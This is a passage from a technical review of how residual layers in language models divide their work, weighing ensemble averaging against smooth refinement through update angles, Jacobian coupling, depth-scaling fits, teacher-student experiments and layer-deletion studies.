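It isn't clear how much a few directions dominate the updates of language models. The low-dimensional subspace in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* came from maps fitted separately around each token, so its directions could differ from one token to the next. CKA, however, depends on directions that dominate across the whole set of inputs. Removing the top directions from the updates would be a more direct test, but Gahtan and colleagues report that control, and the first-token controls, only for states. The CKA scores for updates use the original averaging, so very long first-token vectors could be affecting them.

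Another difference is that CKA centres the updates by subtracting their average, and the cosines don't. If two layers add opposite constant vectors to every token, their updates can look perpendicular even when everything that varies between tokens is aligned. This probably isn't the main cause of the negative cosines. Patrawala and colleagues used a chance baseline that draws each layer's update independently from its own observed outputs, which preserves any constant part. A typical correction was still about three standard deviations from that baseline.

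Small samples can also inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how standard CKA approaches 1, even for unrelated data, as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. For unrelated data with n inputs and d uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the score is about d/(n + d). With 10,000 passages and Llama's width of 4,096, that is 0.29, well below 0.81.

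Changes during training support the view that the two measures capture different things. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through training. Consistent opposition had appeared by 21% and kept strengthening, and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Yet the effective depth of those two OLMo 2 models hardly changed over the checkpoints that Gahtan and colleagues measured, so token-level directions can change substantially with almost no effect on effective depth. To find out how much of the 0.81 comes from rotation, someone would need to compute cosines and CKA for the same individual tokens, then average over passages and remove the top directions one step at a time.

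Cosine similarity between updates is more relevant to smoothness than CKA, because the residual stream adds updates as vectors. If two layers respond to the same features but write in perpendicular directions, their updates can have high CKA, yet the second neither continues the first's change nor helps average out errors in a shared correction. High CKA between updates is therefore weak evidence for smooth refinement or ensemble averaging.

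In models with these negative cosines between neighbouring updates, the shared direction that makes token paths straighter would have to come from layers that aren't neighbours. In the 43-layer example used earlier, the average cosine over all pairs of updates was 0.033. If the 42 neighbouring pairs averaged −0.2, the other 861 pairs would need to average 0.044.

### Alignment of layer Jacobians

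Layers can also be compared using the Jacobian J of each layer's update, which, unlike CKA, takes direction into account. Its singular value decomposition, J = USVᵀ, gives the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly (the columns of V), the corresponding output directions (the columns of U) and the strength of each response (S).

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) studied these matrices in image classifiers with residual connections. After training, the strongest directions matched across layers, but they did not match at initialisation or in networks trained without residual connections. The representations of an image were also equally spaced along a straight line, and the largest singular value at block i was close to 1/i. The equal spacing is consistent with these singular values, because if block i adds 1/i times the incoming vector, the stream grows from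 a to 2a, then 3a, and so on. Li and Papyan used heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they note strengthens the alignment.

Aubry and colleagues extended the comparison to language models and call the alignment coupling. To compare layer l with layer l′, they express the Jacobian of l in the top K singular directions of l′:

A = U′ᵀ J V′

If the two layers share their top directions, A is diagonal and contains the top K singular values of J. The coupling score is 1 minus a fraction, which is the size of the difference between A and that diagonal matrix divided by the sum of the singular values. Layers like layer A and layer B in the example above would score poorly because they write in different directions.

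In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, coupling started low and rose steadily during training. It also became more local, with stronger coupling between adjacent layers than distant ones. This fits gradual change from layer to layer, but measurements within one model can't establish that it behaves like a neural ODE. Language models also lacked two of the regularities that Li and Papyan found in image networks. Their residual stream grew roughly exponentially rather than in equal steps, and the singular values didn't scale consistently with depth.

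Coupled layers can still have large update angles. A Jacobian describes how a layer responds to small changes in its input, so two layers with the same Jacobian can still write different updates. For example, if one layer computes Jx + b and the next computes Jx + c, both have Jacobian J, but b and c can point in any direction. The score also covers only the top K directions. The training measurements used K = 10, in models thousands of dimensions wide.

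Among the language models that Aubry and colleagues compared, those with higher coupling tended to do better on benchmarks. A linear fit on coupling explained 80% of the variance in average benchmark score. Coupling predicted the scores better than parameter count, depth or width did.

This can't show that coupling improves performance. The models differ in training data, amount of training and much else, and longer or better training could raise both coupling and benchmark scores. The models also aren't independent, since they include both Llama 2 and the CodeLlama models that Meta built from it, so the reported p-value of about one in a billion is hard to take at face value. Aubry and colleagues also trained three small image transformers and found that coupling and accuracy rose together across checkpoints (R² = 0.93), but many things improve together as a network trains.

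The coupling formula complicates comparisons between models because layers with no top directions in common don't score zero. They score 1 − 1/√K if their K singular values are equal, and less if the values are unequal. For the benchmark comparison, K was a tenth of the model's width, so with equal values this baseline would be 0.90 at a width of 1,024 and 0.97 at 8,192. Width alone is unlikely to explain the correlation between coupling and benchmark performance, because width predicted benchmark scores less well than coupling did. But some of the differences in coupling could reflect how evenly a layer's response is spread over directions rather than how well the layers align.

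## How fast loss falls with depth

Each of the three accounts of the division of labour also predicts how much an extra layer should reduce a model's loss. The loss is the usual measure of prediction error. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Liu and colleagues derived these predictions and compared them with about 200 training runs. They found that the depth-dependent part of the loss is roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The averaging account predicts this, but so do several other explanations.

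### From layer errors to loss

The derivation follows the gap between the network's vector and the vector it should have reached at the same normalised depth s. Each layer adds two errors to that gap:

gap after layer l = gap before layer l + (1/L)(f − f°) + ∫(f° − f*) ds

Here f is the velocity the layer produces, f° is the best velocity its weights could produce, and f* is the velocity of the target path. The integral covers the layer's interval of depth, which has length 1/L. The first error comes from imperfect training, and the second, the discretisation error, comes from following a curved path in straight steps.

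When the final gap is small, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the gap, because the loss is at its minimum when the gap is zero. L errors of size ε add up to a gap of Lε if they all point the same way, but only about √L ε if they are independent.

In averaging, each layer approximates the whole transformation and contributes 1/L of the result, so its error is of order 1/L. If the errors are independent, they sum to √L × 1/L = 1/√L, and the loss is proportional to the square of that, 1/L. In smooth refinement, each step's error is of order 1/L², as in Euler's method. The table shows the consequences, including how much of the depth-related loss remains when a model goes from 24 layers to 48.

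| Account | Error per layer | How errors add up | Final gap | Loss from depth | Left after doubling from 24 to 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble averaging | 1/L | Independently | 1/√L | 1/L | 1/2 |
| Smooth refinement, well trained | 1/L² | All in one direction | 1/L | 1/L² | 1/4 |
| Smooth refinement, well trained | 1/L² | Independently | 1/L^1.5 | 1/L³ | 1/8 |
| Smooth refinement, poorly trained | 1/L | Independently | 1/√L | 1/L | 1/2 |

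Euler's method gives the second row. Suppose a number starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its size, so it should reach e, about 2.718, after one unit of time. Euler's method reaches 2.664 in 24 steps and 2.690 in 48, so doubling the steps roughly halves the error and cuts its square to about a quarter. But a trained network doesn't have to use Euler's multiplier of 1 + 1/L. Each layer could multiply by e^(1/L) instead and reach e exactly. Training can remove the predictable part of the error in this way, which makes the third row more plausible for a network that has finished training. Liu and colleagues' small networks reached an exponent near 3 on smooth targets.

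The last row makes it hard to infer the mechanism from the exponent. If training leaves each layer's velocity wrong by a fixed amount, loss falls as 1/L under smooth refinement, just as it does under averaging.

If the target path is itself a random walk, a network can't copy it step by step. Each of the L layers would make an error of about 1/√L, and these independent errors would add up to a gap that doesn't shrink with depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the network has to fit the whole transformation at once, which leads to averaging.

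Composition does not imply a particular exponent, because its benefit depends on how many inputs need another level. If the share of inputs that need more than L levels happened to fall as 1/L, composition could produce a 1/L loss too.

### The fit to the Chinchilla models

To measure the exponent in real language models, Liu and colleagues used data from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to balance model size against training data. The losses come from a chart in the original paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed them for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by reading the position and colour of each point. Liu and colleagues then looked up the width and depth of each model from its size, and fitted

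loss = E + c_d/d^p + c_L/L^α + c_T/T^q

where d is the width, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. The formula has seven free parameters: E, three coefficients and three exponents.

They dropped the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, and kept 203. The depth exponent α was 1.2 ± 0.3, the width exponent p was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the data exponent q was 0.30 ± 0.01. The average error was 0.4%. They then fitted the formula to a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, ten times, and the average error was again 0.4%. This is evidence against overfitting, but a random split tests the formula on much the same range of depths as it was fitted to.

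The reconstruction has at least one known flaw, a small error in the axis used to read off model sizes, which the blog Shape of Code found. Correcting it changed one coefficient of the usual size-and-data formula by about 7% and left both exponents the same to two decimal places, so the error probably matters little here.

Depth accounts for only a small part of the loss. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the Chinchilla data with the exponents fixed at 1 for width and depth and 1/3 for data, which gave

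loss = 1.785 + 381/d + 2.98/L + 1084/T^(1/3)

For a model with 24 layers, a width of 1,536 and 100 billion training tokens, the loss comes to 2.39, of which depth contributes 0.12. Doubling the number of layers would lower the loss by 0.06, or under 3%.

This makes the exponent hard to pin down. Suppose the true depth term is 3/L. A curve with a different exponent can match it at both 12 and 48 layers if the constant E shifts slightly to compensate, and the two then differ only in between:

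| Depth exponent | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

An error of 0.4% is about 0.01, nearly as large as the difference in loss between exponents of 1 and 1.5. Some of that error averages out over 203 points, and the quoted uncertainty of ±0.3 looks reasonable. With that uncertainty, the fit can't distinguish an exponent of 1 from 1.5. An exponent of 2 is unlikely, and 3 is six standard errors from the fitted value.

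If layers share some of their errors, as in Peng and colleagues' formula, the shared part doesn't shrink with depth, so the fitted constant E also includes it. A good fit to 1/L therefore doesn't show how much averaging can reduce the layers' error.

Liu and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. Over 200 resamples, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. This is hard to reconcile with the direct estimate of 1.2 ± 0.3. A bootstrap average is normally close to the direct estimate, but this one is more than nine bootstrap standard deviations below it, and the bootstrap's spread is fifteen times smaller than the direct estimate's uncertainty.

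My best guess would be the optimiser, put more exactly: the resampled fits may not have moved far from where they started.

 

The coefficient c_L and the exponent α can change together with almost no effect on the fit, and gradient descent moves slowly in such a flat direction. If every run started with an exponent near 1 and stopped early, all 200 would finish near 1 regardless of the data. This remains a conjecture because the description of the bootstrap doesn't give its starting values or number of steps. The bootstrap spreads for width and data, 0.04 and 0.02, are much closer to the standard errors of the direct fit, which suggests that the problem is specific to the poorly determined depth term. The wider interval is safer to use.

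Liu and Gore's refit supports it, with a depth exponent of 0.97 ± 0.20. They dropped the 10 points with the least training data instead of the 40 with the highest losses, tried 50 random starting points, and let the exponents vary. The data exponent rose from 0.30 to 0.34, a change of about four standard errors, so the choice of points matters more than the quoted uncertainties suggest. The two papers use the same reconstructed data and share two authors, so the refit isn't an independent replication.

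Liu and colleagues replaced L with L − 2 because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest. The exponent fell to 1.1 ± 0.2, which they take as evidence that the middle layers average. But the substitution lowers the exponent of almost any falling curve. Going from 12 to 48 layers multiplies L by 4 and L − 2 by 4.6, so an exponent of 1.2 in L becomes about 1.09 in L − 2.

### Width and depth rise together

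In the Chinchilla models, depth L grows roughly as width d to the power 0.67, so we can distinguish a loss term in 1/L from one in 1/d^0.67 only by using models that depart from this trend. In Farseer, another family of models, width is exactly proportional to depth, and Liu and Gore note that the width and depth coefficients can't be separated at all.

Liu and colleagues point out that exponents of 1 for width d and depth L would explain why loss falls roughly as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters. But along the Chinchilla trend, loss would fall at a similar rate even if the depth term fell as 1/L³. With N roughly 12d²L, the width term falls as N^(−0.37) along the trend and a 1/L depth term as N^(−0.25). If width contributes twice as much loss as depth, their sum falls at about N^(−0.33). A 1/L³ depth term would soon be negligible, leaving N^(−0.37). The published estimates of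 the exponent for Chinchilla, 0.34 and 0.35, lie between 0.33 and 0.37.

The exponents also imply a best combination of width and depth for a given number of parameters. Minimising the sum of the width and depth terms with d²L held fixed makes the best depth proportional to d^(p/α). If both exponents are 1, depth should grow in proportion to width, so a model eight times as wide should have eight times as many layers. If the depth exponent is 3 instead, it should have only twice as many. The Chinchilla models had about four times as many layers for an eightfold increase in width, which would be the best choice if the depth exponent were about 1.5. Only the three largest GPT-3 models increase depth in proportion to width.

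This mismatch is weak evidence against an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the designers searched for the best shape, and they suggest that embeddings and interactions between width and depth may distort the rule in small models. A poor shape also raises the loss only slightly. By Liu and Gore's formula, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, as in the 24-layer example above. A 52-layer model of width 1,040 and a 12-layer model of width 2,170 have about as many parameters as that example, and each would have a loss 0.05 higher. The same method gives a best ratio of 37 for the Pythia models, but that estimate comes from six models, with the exponents fixed in advance.

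### Experiments that vary the shape directly

Training models of different shapes on the same data avoids much of this confusion. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned for each architecture. For the standard transformer, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. The deeper model was also narrower, with a width of 896 instead of 1,216, so the extra depth may not have caused the rise. Liu and Gore's formula predicts a rise of 0.019, close to the measured 0.023, because narrowing the model raises the predicted loss more than adding layers lowers it.

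Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report results that fit the formula much less well. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that beyond a critical depth, extra layers raise the loss. The table compares their results with the formula, assuming that both models in each pair saw the same amount of text:

| Change in shape | Predicted change in loss | Measured change |
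|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 layers, width fixed at 512 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| 24 layers × 1,792 to 80 × 1,024 | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| 40 layers × 2,432 to 72 × 1,792 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| 32 layers × 4,096 to 64 × 2,816 | 0.00 | +0.12 |

The first row is the most direct test because only depth changes. At width 512, the loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.543 with 8 and 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24 and fell to 3.441 with 32. A power law in depth can produce that flattening only if most of the part of the loss that depends on depth is gone by 16 layers.

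Training difficulties could produce the turning point, though. Fahim and Karim used one peak learning rate and one random seed throughout, so the small reversals between 16 and 32 layers may be noise. The larger gaps are less likely to be noise, and Fahim and Karim attribute them to gradients that weaken on the way back to the early layers. But they measured those gradients after 1,000 steps, halfway through learning-rate warmup. Their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales gradients, so small gradients needn't mean small changes to the weights. Their formula for the critical depth gives about 19 layers at a width of 2,432, but their best model at that width had 40. With the depth-adjusted scaling in *Don't be lazy*, loss kept improving up to 128 layers, which suggests that the turning point depends on how the models are trained.

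How fast loss falls with depth also depends on the architecture. Wang and colleagues tested hyper-connections, which gave the model four parallel residual streams, and found that going from 16 to 32 layers lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699. If narrowing the model raises the loss as much as in Liu and Gore's formula, the depth coefficient would have to be about 4.5, compared with 2.8 for the standard transformer. But the parallel streams may also reduce the harm from narrowing, and two depths aren't enough to distinguish a larger coefficient from a different exponent. Model size matters too. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a design that works best with a moderate ratio of depth to width at 400 million parameters but keeps improving with depth at 1.6 billion, where hyper-connections stop improving.

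### Other routes to the same exponent

Some theories predict a different curve. Liu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Levine and colleagues in which the depth term falls exponentially, so the best depth grows only as the logarithm of width. Liu and colleagues reject this because loss follows a power law in model size without visible logarithmic corrections. That argument is weaker than it seems, since the logarithm of width grows by only a third between widths of 1,000 and 10,000. An exponential curve plus a constant can also pass through all three values in the first row of the exponent table. The two curves differ clearly only in deeper models. At 96 layers, the exponential curve gives 0.053 and the 1/L curve gives 0.031.

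*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a power law without any averaging. The paper studies a simplified transformer with linear attention that solves a regression problem from examples in its prompt. Each layer performs one gradient descent step, which at the best step size multiplies the error along a direction of variance λ by about 1 − λ. After 24 layers, less than 1% of the squared error remains where λ is 0.1, but 62% remains where λ is 0.01. Summing the errors over many directions with different variances gives a loss proportional to 1/L^β, where L is the number of layers and β depends on the data.

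If β were near 1 for language, this model would produce the Chinchilla result through successive refinement. But depth gives no benefit in the model when the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt and the prompts are very long, because a single layer can then learn to rescale all the directions at once.

Peng, Liu, Gore and colleagues tested whether this dependence on the data holds for softmax attention, which real transformers use. A single softmax layer could copy the label of one matching example, and further layers didn't help. When the task was to average two labels, the exponent was close to 1 for every data spectrum they tried, while linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. This favours an exponent that doesn't depend on the data, but the main version of their network averages L separate predictions by design, which makes 1/L much easier to obtain than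 in an ordinary transformer.

The remaining possibility is poorly trained smooth refinement. Liu and colleagues set it aside because they are interested in fully trained networks, where smooth refinement predicts an exponent of 3. But language models stop training well before that point. In Liu and Gore's formula, when model size and training data are optimally balanced, limited training accounts for half of the avoidable loss, width for a third and depth for a sixth. In the additive formula, longer training does not change the depth term, but under poorly trained smooth refinement it should shrink that term and raise its exponent. Fitting the depth term separately to short and long training runs would test this, ideally with models that vary in depth at a fixed width.

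## Small networks trained on smooth and non-smooth targets

Nobody knows whether the ideal path through a language model is smooth, so measurements on trained models can't show what produced the models' large update angles or 1/L loss. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on targets whose smoothness they could choose. The depth exponent rose to about 3 with enough training on smooth targets but stayed near 1 on non-smooth targets, where the trained networks also looked more like language models.

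### A teacher with a known path

The experiments train student networks to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with fixed random weights. The teacher has 128 residual layers and a stream of width 32. Each layer normalises the stream and passes it through an MLP with 128 hidden units, without attention. The final vector gives scores for 128 possible outputs, like a vocabulary of 128 tokens. Students have the same design but only 6 to 48 layers. Their streams are as wide as the teacher's, so a narrower stream can't cause their errors.

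In one kind of teacher, all 128 layers are identical, so the velocity depends only on where the vector is, and the path is close to a smooth curve. In the other kind, every layer has independent random weights, and the path resembles a random walk.

The two targets may differ in how far they move the vector, as well as in smoothness. Liu and colleagues scaled the teacher's weights by 1/√128 to keep the total movement moderate, a scale that suits independent layers. If each update shrinks by that factor in both teachers, the aligned updates of identical layers could move the vector up to 11 times as far as those of independent layers.

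The scores are divided by a temperature before they become target probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the probabilities more peaked. If one output scores 1 point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at temperature 0.1. The experiments covered 16 temperatures from 0.01 to 1, with three random teachers at each.

### What the students learned

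Liu and colleagues fitted the students' loss after 40,000 training steps with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/L^α, where L is the student's depth. With independent teacher layers, α was close to 1 at every temperature, but with identical layers it rose from about 1 at low temperatures to 3 at high ones.

The low values of α seem to reflect unfinished training. At temperature 1, α started near 1, then no power law fitted well for a time, and it ended near 3, the value predicted for a well-trained smooth path with independent errors. At lower temperatures, α was still rising after 80,000 steps, even though these students received the teacher's output matrix and had only their MLPs to train. Peaked targets slow learning because many final vectors give almost the same probabilities, so the gradient is weak.

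A further experiment gave each of the student's blocks two MLPs. The first estimated where the vector would be halfway through the step, and the second used that estimate to compute the update. This is called the midpoint method, and on smooth paths it is much more accurate than Euler's method. In the earlier example of a number that should grow from 1 to 2.718, 24 midpoint steps reach 2.7175, while 48 Euler steps, which require the same number of velocity evaluations, reach 2.690.

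| Teacher's layers | Student | Depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Standard, temperature 1, early in training | About 1 |
| Identical | Standard, temperature 1, late in training | About 3 |
| Identical | Standard, low temperature | About 1, still rising |
| Independent | Standard, any temperature | About 1 |
| Identical | Midpoint blocks | About 4 |
| Independent | Midpoint blocks | About 1 |

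Theory predicts an exponent of 4 or 5 for midpoint blocks on a smooth path, depending on whether the layers' errors add up or partly cancel. I find this experiment the most convincing, because a better method for following a smooth curve should improve the exponent only if the layers are following one.

To measure angles, Liu and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's final vector directly, which helped training converge. When the teacher's layers were independent, the students' state angles were even across layers and fell as 1/L, and their update angles were close to 90 degrees. With identical teacher layers, the update angles were smaller but "still far away from zero". Liu and colleagues suggest limited training or symmetries in the network as possible reasons. The training loss may also matter, because it depends only on the final vector and doesn't require a student's intermediate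 vectors to follow the teacher's path.

### Whether these students are averaging

Liu and colleagues conclude that students of the independent-layer teachers average their layers' errors. The state angles support this because their 1/L trend implies a decrease by a factor of 8 from 6 layers to 48. If the students instead copied the random walk in longer steps, each covering several teacher layers, step length would be proportional to 1/√L and the angle would shrink by a factor of only 2.8. All the students also have to move the vector about equally far, and steps that shrink as fast as 1/L can do that only if they point partly in the same direction.

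Update angles near 90 degrees are harder to reconcile with averaging. In the earlier model of a shared correction plus independent noise, the squared error relative to the squared length of the total correction is (1 − c)/(Lc), where c is the cosine between updates. For a 24-layer student:

| Relative squared error | Cosine between updates | Update angle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 86° |
| 10% | 0.29 | 73° |
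| 1% | 0.81 | 36° |

If a student matched the teacher to within 1% while its updates were nearly perpendicular, it could not be averaging in this simple way. Its layers' errors would have to offset one another, or the layers would have to compute different things. The experiments produced both losses and angles, but the paper doesn't compare them in this way.

The 1/L trend might also depend on the total number of hidden units rather than the number of layers, as the sampling error does in Chizat's theory. Every student had 128 hidden units per layer, so the total increased with depth. Training students with wider MLPs at the same depth would separate the effects of depth and total hidden units. The trend must also end at some depth, since a 128-layer student could copy the teacher exactly.

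That theory also allows a case between the two kinds of teacher, where the path is smooth on average but individual steps are jagged, so large update angles alone don't establish a random walk. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) proves this kind of limit under weaker conditions on the network's shape. But the theorem covers a fixed number of training steps, and longer training can remove more of the sampling noise from the output. The students that reached an exponent of 3 must have removed most of it, because its contribution to the loss would otherwise have fallen only as 1/L.

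### Retrieval with linear and softmax attention

Unlike those students, the attention-only networks of Peng and colleagues have attention. Each prompt contains example vectors with numerical labels and a test vector without a label. The labels follow a linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt. In the easy task, the prompt is so long that one example nearly matches the test vector, and the network only has to copy that example's label. In the hard task, described earlier, the network has to average the labels of the two best matches. Both tasks resemble what the second half of an induction head does. An induction head is a circuit in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next.

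The comparison was between softmax and linear attention. Softmax exponentiates the similarity scores, so it can put nearly all the weight on a few examples. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights and can't exclude irrelevant examples. One softmax layer is enough for the easy task because the weight on the matching example approaches 1 during training.

With linear attention, the easy task took many layers, and the depth exponent ranged from 1.1 to 3.3 across seven data spectra (how variance is spread over directions). For one spectrum, Bordelon and colleagues' construction, which applies the same step at every layer, gives an exponent of 1.0. The best possible combination of steps that can differ freely would give 2.0. The trained networks reached 1.49, so layers that differ from one another can refine faster than identical ones.

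Softmax attention gave exponents close to 1 on the hard task, but only 0.79 to 0.88 on a version with 16 labels to average, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. Peng and colleagues suggest that the exponents for this version may approach 1 only in deeper networks.

One softmax layer does poorly on the hard task because it can't easily give two examples equal weight and the rest none. Suppose the three highest similarities are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and ignore the other examples. The correct weights are 50%, 50% and 0%. If the layer multiplies the similarities by 20 before exponentiating, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If it multiplies them by 60, the third weight drops to almost zero, but the second drops to 5%. A layer can learn a better measure of similarity, but it has to use the same one for every prompt.

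Averaging the weights from several softmax layers can give weights that no single layer could produce. If attention is linear and the examples don't change between layers, one layer could produce the average by itself, so extra layers would add nothing. This is a good argument that nonlinearity matters here. The experimental comparison is weaker evidence, because the linear networks also updated the examples' labels from layer to layer and the main softmax networks did not.

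### Averaging by construction

In the main softmax network, every layer reads the same examples and the output is the average of the layers' predictions, so the loss follows the earlier formula for correlated errors. Squaring the average error gives L squared errors, with mean A_L, and L(L − 1) products of errors from different layers, with mean C_L:

R_L = (1/L²) [L A_L + L(L − 1) C_L] = C_L + (A_L − C_L)/L

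The formula holds for any L predictions, so it doesn't by itself imply that loss falls as 1/L, as Peng and colleagues point out. That also requires the shared error C_L and the part that cancels, A_L − C_L, to approach constants as layers are added, which both did in these networks.

The shared error C_L rises toward its limit as L grows, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/L. This rise offsets some of the benefit of averaging. For instance, if C_L is 1 − 1/L and A_L − C_L is 3, the loss is 1 + 2/L, rather than the 1 + 3/L it would be if C_L stayed at 1. The rise also suggests that the layers' remaining errors are not independent, and that training the layers together seems to make these errors partly complementary, especially when there are few layers.

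A comparison on 10,240 new prompts supports the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues ranked the prompts separately for a 1-layer and a 256-layer network, by how well that network chose its examples. The 1-layer network did slightly better on its best prompts than the 256-layer network did on its own best, but much worse on its worst. Peng and colleagues suggest that different layers may specialise in different kinds of prompts. If so, the layers would be dividing the work as well as averaging.

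The design guarantees averaging, but the layers could still all have learned the same rule. In that case, A_L − C_L would be zero and depth would not help.

An appendix relaxes the design one feature at a time, using data that vary equally in all directions:

| Change to the network | Do later layers use earlier results? | Effect of depth on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer has its own value matrix | No | Falls roughly as 1/L |
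| Inputs and labels share one stream | Yes, through the test token's vector | Falls roughly as 1/L beyond moderate depth |
| Examples' labels change between layers, two labels to average | Hardly | Falls in a way consistent with 1/L |
| Examples' labels change between layers, 16 labels to average | Yes | No improvement |

Giving each layer its own value matrix, which transforms the labels it retrieves, leaves the predictions parallel, so it doesn't test whether averaging was built in. The third row doesn't test this very well either. In a two-layer network, each example attended almost entirely to itself, so the extra updates only rescaled the labels. With 16 labels to average, the examples exchanged a lot of information, which the network used to subtract a background common to all the examples. A few layers were enough to do this.

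The single-stream version is therefore the best evidence that the 1/L trend can hold when layers depend on one another. Peng and colleagues describe the relaxed results as signals rather than proof of a lasting trend, because much deeper versions required too much compute to train.

### From small networks to language models

The teacher-student experiments show that the structure of the target can change both the depth exponent and the update angles of a residual network, but they can't show which kind of target language modeling is. Liu and colleagues infer this from the similarity between the small networks and language models, which also have a loss term of roughly 1/L, state angles that fall as 1/L and large update angles. They call the similarity in hidden states qualitative, describe averaging as the likely explanation, and say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms that would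 produce the same pattern.

The exponent is weaker evidence than this match suggests. Liu and Gore place language models late in training in the low-temperature regime, where output probabilities are peaked. Students of both smooth and non-smooth teachers had exponents near 1 there. The students with smooth targets did not reach an exponent of 3 within the available training, and language models may not either.

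The update angles were large for both kinds of student, so telling the two apart would require a numerical comparison at matched depths that accounts for width. At width 32, the cosine of an 80-degree angle is about the size typical of two random directions. In Pythia-410M, whose residual stream is 32 times as wide, the same cosine is more than five times the typical size.

The teachers also cover only two extremes. Real targets might need weights that change gradually with depth, or groups of similar layers with abrupt changes between them. None of the teachers was built to require composition, so the experiments don't show what composition would look like. Liu and colleagues argue that leaving out attention shouldn't affect how loss scales with depth, but they didn't test this. The retrieval experiments include attention, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism they found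 may not operate in full language models.

Liu and Gore go further, hypothesizing that the depth exponent is fixed at 1 for current language models and that data and architecture change only the coefficient.

The accounts could be tested without knowing the target by training language models of several depths with standard and midpoint blocks, then comparing the exponents. Midpoint blocks should raise the exponent under smooth refinement but change only the coefficient under averaging. The models would need unusually long training, because when they are poorly trained, smooth refinement gives an exponent of 1 with either type of block.

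## Removing, swapping and skipping layers

Anyone with a real language model's weights can delete a layer, swap two or skip one, and see how the predictions change, even though nobody can choose the model's target. These tests give good evidence against strict composition, but they are much worse at distinguishing smooth refinement from averaging.

### What each account predicts

In strict composition, each layer depends on the level below it, so deleting a middle layer should ruin the prediction, and swapping two layers should do nearly as much damage. In smooth refinement and averaging, each of the L layers supplies about 1/L of the total movement, so deleting one layer from a 24-layer model displaces the final vector by about 4% of that movement. The loss should change even less, because it rises roughly with the square of a small displacement.

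Swapping two neighbours should do less damage still, because both updates remain. Suppose one layer adds Ah to a stream h and the next adds Bh to the stream it receives, where A and B are matrices. The pair turns h into

h + Ah + Bh + BAh

In the opposite order, the last term is ABh instead. If each matrix changes the stream by at most 1/L of its length, the two results differ by at most 2/L², or 0.35% for 24 layers. In smooth refinement A and B are also nearly equal, so the difference shrinks faster, as 1/L³. This faster shrinkage could in principle distinguish smooth refinement from averaging, but only by comparing models of several depths, because both accounts predict little damage in any single model.

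A sharper test would replace two neighbours with one of them at double strength. This displaces the stream by the difference between the two updates. If the updates have equal length and an angle θ between them, the difference is 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as one update:

| Update angle | Displacement relative to deleting one layer |
|---|---|
| 4° (smooth path, 24 layers) | 0.07 |
| 60° | 1.00 |
| 78° | 1.26 |
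| 90° | 1.41 |

If representations change smoothly from layer to layer, running a layer twice is an almost perfect substitute for running its neighbour. If layers instead average out one another's errors, the repetition also doubles that layer's error. In that case, when the two layers' updates are more than 60 degrees apart, repeating the layer moves the residual stream further from its original value than deleting the neighbour would.

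Moving a layer far up or down the stack could also help distinguish between two possibilities. A layer that estimates the whole correction should work nearly as well anywhere, but a layer on a curving path would still push in the direction that suited its original position.

A model can tolerate losing a layer even if that layer isn't redundant. For example, if 24 layers each add an update of equal length, and the updates are all orthogonal, deleting one update turns their sum by only about 12 degrees, even though no other layer makes the same update.

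### Lesions in image networks

Veit and colleagues based their ensemble account on lesion studies, which damage part of a trained network and measure the effect. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block had no noticeable effect, except for the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest.

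Deleting more blocks raised the error rate gradually, from about 6% for the full network to around 20% with 10 blocks gone. The error rate was much higher with 20 gone. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised it gradually.

Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. Deleting a block removes half of all the paths through the network, but most of those are long, and nearly all of the gradient during training came from shorter paths, which pass through 5 to 17 blocks. A single deletion removes only 20% of the paths that pass through 11 blocks, for example. An ensemble would decline gradually like this, but so would any long sum of small contributions.

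Greff and colleagues pointed out that the ensemble account doesn't explain how a block can still work when its input changes. They propose that the blocks within a stage refine the same features, and that a new level of representation begins only where the network changes the size of its representation. Deleting a block would then only give the next one a rougher estimate of features it can already process. This proposal fits the greater damage from deleting the blocks that shrink the image. It also fits the shuffling result, since the swaps never moved a block out of its stage.

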